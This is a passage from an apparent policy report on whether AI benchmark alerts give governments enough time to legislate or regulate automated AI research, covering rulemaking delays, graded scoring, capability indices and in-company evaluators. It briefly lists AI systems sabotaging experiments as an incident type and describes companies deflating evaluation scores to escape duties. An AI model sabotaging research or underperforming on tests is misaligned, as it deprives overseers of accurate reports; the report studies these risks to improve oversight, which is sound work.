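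Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* found that agencies took a median of only 13 months to issue rules, including some they issued almost instantly. If that figure runs from proposal to final rule, it is close to the median of about a year for the same stage in GAO's cases.

The Cato study also found large differences between agencies. The centre that runs the public health-insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid took just over a year to complete its median rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, completed four rules in the period, which took a decade on average. Industry almost always fights OSHA's rules, so the agency prepares them slowly. An agency regulating AI research would have few companies to deal with, but those companies could afford a long fight, so its rules might well take longer than the median.

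### Faster routes for agencies

An agency can skip the proposal stage if it finds "good cause", meaning that inviting comments first would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. It then usually publishes an interim final rule, which can take effect immediately, and asks for comments afterwards. In April 2020, the health department used one to loosen Medicare and Medicaid rules, 66 days after declaring COVID-19 a public health emergency.

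It is uncommon for agencies to issue major rules without proposing them first. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued 116 of them as interim final rules with no earlier proposal, citing good cause for 82. Another 12 were direct final rules, which are meant for changes unlikely to be opposed. Outside the pandemic, agencies issued between two and ten major rules a year in these two ways, compared with 45 in 2020.

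Interim rules can stay in place for a long time. Agencies issued no final version of 64 of the 116 interim rules during the period GAO examined. An agency that acted quickly on an alert therefore might not have to repeat the work later.

A benchmark score probably would not count as good cause. GAO's study of the 60-day wait also sorted the reasons agencies gave when they claimed good cause to shorten it. Of 70 such rules over four years, 31 responded to an emergency, and all but three of those concerned COVID-19. Agencies cited a legal deadline for 17 rules and a law that required or allowed them to skip the usual steps for 12. A company suing over an AI rule could argue that a rising test score was not an emergency and that the agency had time to take comments. If a court agreed, it could strike down the rule.

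Some agencies have emergency powers of their own. OSHA can issue an emergency temporary standard if workers face a "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. On 9 September 2021 President Biden announced that large employers would have to make their staff get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take regular tests. OSHA published an emergency standard with this requirement 57 days later, on 5 November, whereas its standards usually take a decade. An appeals court suspended it the next day. Another court lifted the suspension in December, but the Supreme Court blocked the standard on 13 January 2022.

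More than 700,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by the time OSHA published that standard. The courts mainly doubted that the agency had the power to issue it, not that the disease was dangerous. An agency that tried to stretch an old law to cover automated AI research could lose for the same reason, even if everyone accepted the benchmark result.

### Two executive measures and how they ended

A president can sign an executive order without a vote or a comment period, but the order can only direct agencies to use powers they already have. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring companies that were training very large models to report their plans, security and safety test results. The main reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, more than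 any known model had used at the time.

The White House announced at the end of January 2024 that the reporting requirement was in place. In September the department proposed a regular rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The requirement had taken three months to set up and lasted about a year.

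The AI chip export rule lasted even less time. It limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and restricted exports of the most capable models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. US law exempts export controls from the usual comment process, so the Commerce Department could issue the rule as an interim final rule. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), it took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the change of president, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. They had a full year to comply with a few provisions, according to *Advanced Compute Resources* from BIS, the bureau in charge of export controls.

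Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* reports that on 13 May, two days before the compliance date, the new administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. It didn't complete the formal steps for withdrawal. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations when GAO later examined the announcement at a senator's request, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A government can therefore stop enforcing a rule by announcement, without formally repealing it.

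Both measures ended mainly because the presidency changed hands. They show that an executive measure is far easier to undo than a law such as SB 53, which California's legislature would have to vote to repeal. Other executive measures may last longer, but a company that expects an order to lapse has less reason to spend money on complying with it.

### Laws passed within weeks

Legislatures can move much faster in a crisis. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Five days later the US Treasury asked Congress for power to buy up to $700 billion of bad assets. The House rejected the first bill on 29 September, and share prices plunged. A revised version became law on 3 October, 18 days after the bank's failure.

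Congress moved even faster in 2020. Senators introduced the CARES Act, a pandemic relief package of about $2 trillion, on 19 March, and the president signed it on 27 March. The Act required the Small Business Administration to skip the usual comment process for its new loan programme, and the agency released its first rule six days after the signing.

In both cases the harm was already visible. The day before the CARES Act became law, the government reported that 3.3 million people had claimed unemployment benefits in a single week. Congress had reacted more slowly to the official warning. The health department declared a public health emergency on 31 January, but the first emergency funding law came five weeks later and the CARES Act eight weeks later.

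Both laws also mostly provided money. Governments can usually agree on a rescue faster than on new duties for an industry, because recipients seldom fight a rescue. The Dodd–Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation after the financial crisis, became law on 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed, when the damage was already widely visible. Agencies needed several more years to write the rules under it. Restricting automated AI research would be more like passing Dodd–Frank than rescuing the banks.

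### What a test score can justify

When a legislature receives an alert about a benchmark, its evidence is a score, such as 51% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can rerun scientific code. It cannot point to a visible crisis such as a collapsed bank or a full hospital. Opponents of legislation could reasonably reply that agents later solved almost all of CORE-Bench and still could not run a research project alone, and supporters would have to explain why the next benchmark was different.

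The EU, California and New York all adopted duties for developers of advanced AI models without a disaster to prompt them, and Executive Order 14110 set its threshold above every model then known. But the three laws took between 12 and 51 months to impose their duties, which is an ordinary pace for legislation. Visible harm seems to make governments act faster, at least when they are handing out money. However, two famous crises are weak evidence for this, since many visible harms never lead to a law.

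A government whose only warning is a benchmark score should expect lawmaking and rulemaking to take their usual time, unless its legislature has already enacted powers that a score can trigger. For a new law, one year is optimistic and two years would not be unusual. A US agency that already has the authority might take one to four years to issue a normal rule. An executive order might take three months, but it requires existing legal powers and a president willing to act on a forecast.

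The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The report gives no measurements of how long laws take, but the EU's record supports the claim. The state laws were faster, but even in a year, the length of task that models can complete grows about tenfold at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

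Bengio and colleagues call the choice facing governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't propose how much evidence should be enough. A benchmark score is stronger evidence than a guess about the future but weaker evidence than an observed harm.

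Slow legislation can also end up relying on the wrong measure. Bengio and colleagues give the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, which such a threshold doesn't count. The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined large developers by computing power, but the final version defines them by yearly revenue of more than $500 million. That definition won't go out of date when training methods change, but it would miss a company that kept a very capable model for its own research instead of selling it.

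## Comparing warning time with response time, and ways to narrow the gap

A benchmark gives enough warning if the usable warning time is at least as long as the response time. The table below subtracts 6.8 months from each of three estimates of warning time to account for the delays before a government knows that a model has reached the alert level. All figures are in months.

| Estimate | Warning time | Usable warning | Source of the warning time |
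|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 3.2 | A smooth curve through CORE-Bench's scores, with the alert at 50% |
| Middle | 18 | 11.2 | Five doublings of the time horizon at the current 3.6 months each |
| Long | 35 | 28.2 | Five doublings at the long-run pace of seven months each |

Governments could get less warning than the short estimate. CORE-Bench was saturated only about four months after its scores would have triggered an alert at 50%, so with the same delays a government would have learned of the alert almost three months after saturation. The long estimate assumes that progress slows down. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but in November 2026 horizons were still growing about tenfold a year.

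The next table compares these estimates with the time allowed for four kinds of response: 24 months for an ordinary statute, 42 months for an ordinary US agency rule, two months for an emergency rule, and three months for a measure under an existing legal power. The three-month figure is how long the reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110 took.

| Response | Months needed | Short (3.2) | Middle (11.2) | Long (28.2) |
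|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | 24 | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Ordinary agency rule | 42 | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Emergency rule | 2 | In time | In time | In time |
| Power already in law | 3 | In time | In time | In time |

Faster statutes and rules would do somewhat better. A law as quick as California's SB 53, which took 12 months, would take less than a month longer than the middle estimate of warning time. An agency working at the pace of the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose four rules in GAO's study took an average of 1.3 years, would finish within the long estimate.

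If progress doubles in speed, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, the warning time halves but the delays may stay the same.

| Response | Months needed | Short (−1.8) | Middle (2.2) | Long (10.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | 24 | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Ordinary agency rule | 42 | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Emergency rule | 2 | Too late | In time | In time |
| Power already in law | 3 | Too late | Too late | In time |

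Even a law passed as quickly as SB 53 now comes too late under the long estimate. Under the short estimate, the capability arrives before the government learns of the alert, so no response can be in time.

The response times have the firmest basis because they come from real cases. But the 24 months is a round figure within a wide range, and the two fastest responses have few precedents. The Supreme Court also blocked OSHA's emergency vaccine standard, so a court may block an emergency rule even if it is issued in time. The doubling times are also measured.

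The weakest input is the assumption that five doublings separate the alert from the capability the government fears. Five doublings from today's longest horizon would reach tasks of about five months' full-time work by mid-2028. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems automate months-long research projects by then. This agreement supports the assumption only weakly, because both figures extend recent trends. Four of the 6.8 months of delay are also assumed.

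### Harder tasks and fresh ones

Benchmarks with longer tasks would give more warning, but they have become expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a METR researcher, estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take skilled people at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, excluding design costs. By comparison, the science test GPQA cost about $100,000, a figure that shocked many academics in 2024.

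The best models are already at 27 hours, so those 32-hour tasks would add less than a month of warning at the current pace. Tasks of 320 hours would add nearly 13 months, but at the same hourly rate the human attempts would cost over $10 million. A government could afford that, though it might struggle to find enough specialists with two months to spare.

Building the benchmark also uses up some of the extra warning time it provides. One person working 40 hours a week needs eight weeks for a single 320-hour attempt. If design and checking take another four months, the benchmark comes out six months from now with about seven months of useful life left. The METR researcher warns that new benchmarks may saturate before they are finished. At the current rate of progress, the researcher expects that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

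According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, testing AI research at a realistic scale also takes so many chips that it is costly or impractical, depending on the scale. A benchmark could use smaller experiments, but a high score would then be weaker evidence that a model can do the research that AI companies do.

One reader of the METR researcher's post suggested using problems that nobody has solved, as First Proof does in mathematics. Evaluators would not have to time human experts on them first. Each problem works only once, because its solution may enter later models' training data. But evaluators can give the same batch to several models at once to see how much newer ones have improved. An AI research version would need problems whose solutions are easy to check, which would leave out much of the judgment that agents still lack.

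Replacing old tasks with new ones of the same difficulty protects against memorised answers but doesn't raise the level of ability needed to saturate the benchmark. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend tests that change monthly, tests that generate new questions each time, and private questions under strict access controls. These measures would make an alert more trustworthy, but only harder questions would lengthen the time between the alert and saturation.

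Adding harder tasks to a benchmark may extend its usefulness by only a few months. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to its suite and removed flawed ones. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the best models were again hard to measure about four months after the update.

Refreshing a benchmark can also make new scores hard to compare with old ones. Dong, Zhan and Hu examined the reports that seven AI developers published with 57 of their leading models. Only a third of the results on agent benchmarks were comparable with those of the same developer's previous leading model, because the developer had changed the benchmark, its version, the subset of tasks or the scaffold. A government that had set an alert level of 50% on the old version would have to work out the equivalent score on the new one.

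Linking easier tasks to harder ones may not require much extra testing. In an experiment with ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, re-running only three old agents was enough to link an easier half of the tasks to a harder half. The accuracy was within one to three points of that from re-running every old agent.

### Graded scores instead of pass or fail

A benchmark can stop separating the best models because its scoring is too crude, even if its tasks are still hard. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) tested this in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* by re-scoring existing results. On ALE-Bench, agents try to find the best solutions they can to 40 problems with no known perfect answer. The top ten models are statistically tied when an agent passes by matching the median human contestant, but they fall into three groups when better solutions earn higher scores.

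Their graded score for quantities such as running speed is

s = G × min{3, max[0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)]}

G is 1 if the solution works and 0 if it doesn't. J is the agent's result, J_base is a basic solution's, and J_ref is a human expert's result. Suppose a basic program handles 100 requests a second and an expert's version handles 200. An agent that reaches 150 scores log 1.5 / log 2, or about 0.58. One that reaches 400 scores 2, and any agent at 800 or above scores the maximum of 3. Pass-or-fail scoring would give the agents at 400 and 800 the same mark as the expert.

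If the best result improves by the same factor each month, the score rises at a constant rate. Going from 1 to 3 then takes twice as long as going from 0 to 1, so a benchmark on which models reached 1 after ten months could remain useful for another 20. Twenty months is an upper limit because the code may not be able to run eight times as fast. Dong and colleagues don't measure the extension in months. But on ALE-Bench, pass-or-fail scoring already gave the top ten models released by the end of 2025 the same score, while graded scoring still separated the top ten models released later.

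Raising the pass mark to the level of the contest winner worked badly. It separated the newer models somewhat, but 89% of the older ones scored zero on every task. A government using this bar would see almost no progress until models were already very good, so it would get little early warning.

The benefit depends heavily on the benchmark. The table shows how many statistically distinct groups Dong and colleagues found among the top ten models, or among all seven for SWE-fficiency.

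| Benchmark | Task | Runs that beat the human or expert reference | Groups with pass or fail | Groups with graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Programming contests | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | Speeding up numerical programs | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | Speeding up existing software | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | Kaggle competitions | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | Mainly software and research engineering | 3.7% | 3 | Not available |

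On MLE-bench, the benchmark closest to AI research, graded scores made the ranking slightly less clear. Some Kaggle results are extreme, which can make an average less reliable. Pass-or-fail scores still separated the best agents well, with a saturation index of 0.10, although the default formula of Akhtar and colleagues gives about 0.8. The two values differ partly because Dong and colleagues compare models task by task, which removes much of the noise caused by differences in task difficulty. A government could therefore keep some benchmarks useful for longer just by choosing a better statistical test.

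Partial credit doesn't help either if it is capped at the human level. On ALE-Bench, scoring capped this way left all ten models tied. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that PaperBench already gives partial credit from 0 to 1 and has no pass-or-fail rule. But an agent can't earn more than full marks for rebuilding a paper, so graded scoring alone would add no months of warning.

Many tasks also have nothing suitable to measure. Dong and colleagues checked all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work through a command line, and found that only 18 compare a quantity with a threshold, as do none of the 30 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified. Where a task has such a quantity, recording it is cheap. Re-running 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models cost about $115 and meant changing one or two lines of test code per task. On one task, three models passed every run, but Claude Opus 5's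 median speed-up was 10.9-fold and the other two models' was 1.3-fold, about the same as the reference solution's.

Graded scoring doesn't fix faulty tests. For the median agent, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the SWE-bench Verified solutions that had passed the original tests. At that rate, a reported score of 50% would mean a true score of about 41%, and an alert set at 50% would go off too early. Checking the tests would reduce such false alarms but wouldn't give a government any more time.

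### Forecasts from many benchmarks at once

An alert can also come earlier if it relies on a forecast. Forecasting from one benchmark works badly when its scores jump, as CORE-Bench's did. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale so that a trend can continue after each of them saturates. Their method became the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

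score = σ[α(C − D)], where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability and D the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α shows how quickly the score rises as capability increases. A computer finds the values that together best fit all 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model has to take every benchmark, as long as enough models have several benchmarks in common.

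GPT-4 rates 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 rates 2.65. On an easy test with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93%. On an invented harder test with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 4, it predicts 0.4% and 20%. When models saturate the easy test, evaluators can switch to the harder one and keep the same scale.

The index has grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and now includes PostTrainBench. Epoch AI has to correct some scores because of faulty questions. At least two-fifths of the questions in the first version of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, were faulty.

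Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which they convert into time horizons that grow about 7.6-fold a year. At that rate, the best horizon would have grown from GPT-5's 2.3 hours in August 2025 to about 29 hours by November 2026, and METR reported 27 hours. This is encouraging, but it is a single check, and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

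Longer forecasts are much less certain. For October 2028, Ho and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that range is about three and a half doublings above the bottom, or roughly 18 months of progress at their doubling time of around five months. The interval also doesn't account for changes in the trend itself. For example, a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low because reasoning models soon sped up progress.

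Issuing an alert when the forecast puts the alert level 12 months away adds 12 months of warning if the forecast is correct. This raises the short estimate of usable warning from 3.2 to 15.2 months, which is enough for a law as quick as SB 53 but not for one that takes two years. If progress doubles in speed just after the forecast, the model reaches the alert level in six months, so a cautious planner should count on at most six extra months.

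Ho and colleagues also tested whether the scale could be used to detect a sudden speed-up. In simulations with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average (14% to 54%, depending on the conditions). If progress really speeds up in one period out of ten and the method never misses it, fewer than one alarm in four would be real. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a shorter account for general readers, mentions the quick detection but not the false alarms.

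The method can also miss real changes. In the historical data, the method showed progress becoming 1.95 times as fast from April 2024. This large change would not have triggered an alarm because the threshold was a factor of two. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method alongside other evidence to decide what to investigate further. It isn't clearly faster than METR's visit to Anthropic, which took 2.8 months, but it costs very little and needs no access to a company.

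A joint scale is harder to distort than a single benchmark because a developer would have to tune its models to dozens of benchmarks. But it can hide specialised progress. Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and lower on a test of locating places from images. If a company's models improved quickly at AI research but slowly at everything else, the joint scale would understate the danger. A government could build a separate index from research-automation benchmarks, but few models have been tested on enough of them for a reliable fit.

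### Signals from inside companies

Companies could report how much research AI is actually doing. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures drawn from experiments, staff surveys, daily operations and company records. For confidential reports to governments, they single out four:

- how far AI takes part in major decisions, such as which research to pursue or whether to start a training run
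- incidents in which AI systems try to undermine research, for instance by sabotaging experiments
- how a company divides its computing power among research activities
- the share of research spending that goes on computing power

None of these measures saturates as a benchmark does, but each can mislead. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on researchers, so computing is 80% of the total. If it doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 89% without any automation. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. More AI involvement in major decisions, combined with more defects in AI-written work, would be a greater concern than either alone.

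These figures mostly show automation after it has begun, so they wouldn't provide earlier warning than a well-chosen benchmark. They could still save time by confirming an alert. On average, a monthly report would reach officials about two weeks after a change, compared with six weeks for the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires.

Surveys are quick but provide weak evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 saturated Anthropic's tests, the company relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers to judge whether the model could replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said it couldn't. In its May review, METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, broad questions and framing. It also found that the company's argument did not account for the possibility that research could speed up greatly before full automation. Experiments that measure how much AI helps people are more reliable,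 but they can take months.

Giving evaluators more permanent access would save the most time. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require outside evaluation before companies use a model internally, or place auditors inside some companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations inspectors at power plants. If evaluators could test each new model on its first day of internal use, the two-month delay before release would disappear. Checking a score might take two weeks instead of 2.8 months, since the evaluators would already know the company's systems. With the other delays unchanged, the total would fall from 6.8 months to 2.5.

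| | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable warning with current delays | 3.2 | 11.2 | 28.2 |
| With evaluators already inside | 7.5 | 15.5 | 32.5 |
| With evaluators inside and half the warning time | 2.5 | 6.5 | 15.0 |

The extra 4.3 months help most when progress is fast. On the short estimate with half the warning time, they turn a 1.8-month deficit into 2.5 months of usable warning, enough for an emergency rule. But the two weeks are an assumption and cover only a check of scores. Finding out why research is speeding up would still take longer.

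The company also has to give evaluators enough access. Chan and colleagues' criticism of SB 53's reporting rules also covers New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so existing rules give officials little to use as a trigger. Private data is also needed to estimate the research measure Chan and colleagues most want, the returns to research effort. It compares how fast AI adds research labour with how fast new improvements become harder to find. Fully automated research keeps speeding up if the measure is above 1, and the speed-up fades if it is below 1.

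Central estimates of the returns in three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but they are very uncertain. If returns stayed that high and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. At that speed, a response that took three months would arrive after as much progress as now takes two and a half years. Estimating the returns requires figures on how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Having those estimates early would show how much harm a late response might do, though it wouldn't give governments more months of warning.

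### Powers that evidence can activate

If a government passes a law before the alert, most of the response time falls in a period when delay does less damage. Using an existing power that takes three months, instead of passing a statute that takes 24, saves 21 months after the alert, more than any of the improvements above. Chan and colleagues argue that officials need to prepare measures in advance because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking. Their suggestions include emergency plans, safety conditions for continuing automated research, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres.

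Companies already make promises of this kind, called "if-then commitments" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A company agrees to take certain steps if a model reaches a specified capability. Amazon's safety framework, for example, lists automated AI research among its critical capabilities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that such commitments specify who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. It argues that governments should be able to check and enforce them, and should know well before a threshold is reached who would act and with what authority and resources.

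A legal power isn't enough if officials can't tell whether a company is obeying. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a much stricter regime, in which governments ban the largest training runs, track AI chips and, if dangerous systems already exist, monitor data centres for forbidden work such as automated AI research. Installing this monitoring would take much longer than signing an order, so a legal power to pause research could meet the three-month test before officials are able to enforce it. A duty to report scores and admit evaluators needs less equipment, so it could more realistically be activated quickly.

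Sarma and colleagues propose different evidence for different types of policy. They want security and safety measures to respond to what models can do, even before release. Help for displaced workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, though the systems for paying and retraining them need to be built in advance. Support for research and training should continue regardless of forecasts. Under this scheme, a research-automation score is a reasonable trigger for inspecting a company but a poor one for a jobs programme.

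They also give two examples of triggers for reassessing plans: AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Whether the second has been met depends on how automation is measured. At Anthropic, AI was writing over 80% of the approved code by May 2026, so a trigger based on code would already have been met. But in August, AI systems completed only 26% of research and development work with just high-level supervision. At its average rate of growth since March, that share would pass 50% in January 2027.

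Sarma and colleagues oppose automatic trip wires. They note that AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any single milestone causing a dramatic policy change. Thresholds are hard to choose beforehand, people dispute their meaning when models reach them, and the right response depends on circumstances. The disputes are a serious problem, but the history can also support the case for automatic trip wires, because those milestones had no legal consequences and governments could ignore them.

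One compromise is to make only the least burdensome steps automatic. Once a score is confirmed, the company could have to admit evaluators and report more often, while a pause would still need a minister's decision and would expire after a few weeks unless the legislature renewed it. A false alarm would mainly waste staff time. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use a badly written power to slow every company except a favoured one, and the expiry date would limit that danger.

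Companies have often had reasons to make their scores look high. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the model it released. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced its results. Once a high score brings new duties, a company has a reason to make its scores look low. It could use a weak scaffold, stop before the model's best attempt or not run the test.

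Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing the scaffold and running the test themselves. A joint index also helps a little, because a company that deliberately did badly on dozens of public benchmarks would make its product look worse to customers. Neither measure works well for a model the company keeps to itself, unless evaluators have access to it.

A fixed number in a law can go out of date even if everyone reports honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes this point about the training-compute threshold in the EU AI Act. The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so raising the threshold tenfold, as some researchers recommend, would keep pace for only about 20 months. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold but has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

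A benchmark score could become outdated before a US agency replaced it, since the update would take about three and a half years if it needed an ordinary rule. A law could instead name the capability, such as completing a month-long research project, and let the agency update a published list of tests within limits set by the law. That would give companies less certainty, and a court might object if the limits were too loose.

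The three months needed to use an existing power include setting up the reporting system. If the forms, staff and test procedures were ready beforehand, one month seems possible, though no case here confirms it. If evaluators were also already inside the companies, a one-month response would be fast enough under all three estimates, even if the warning time halved.

The law would still have to exist before the alert. If a bill introduced when the new US Congress meets in January 2027 needed 24 months, it would take effect in January 2029, about half a year after the mid-2028 date in the extrapolations. At SB 53's pace, it would take effect in January 2028. Adding the power to a bill already under negotiation might be quicker, as it was for the EU's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images, but AI companies would have much more reason to fight inspections of their research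 than that ban.
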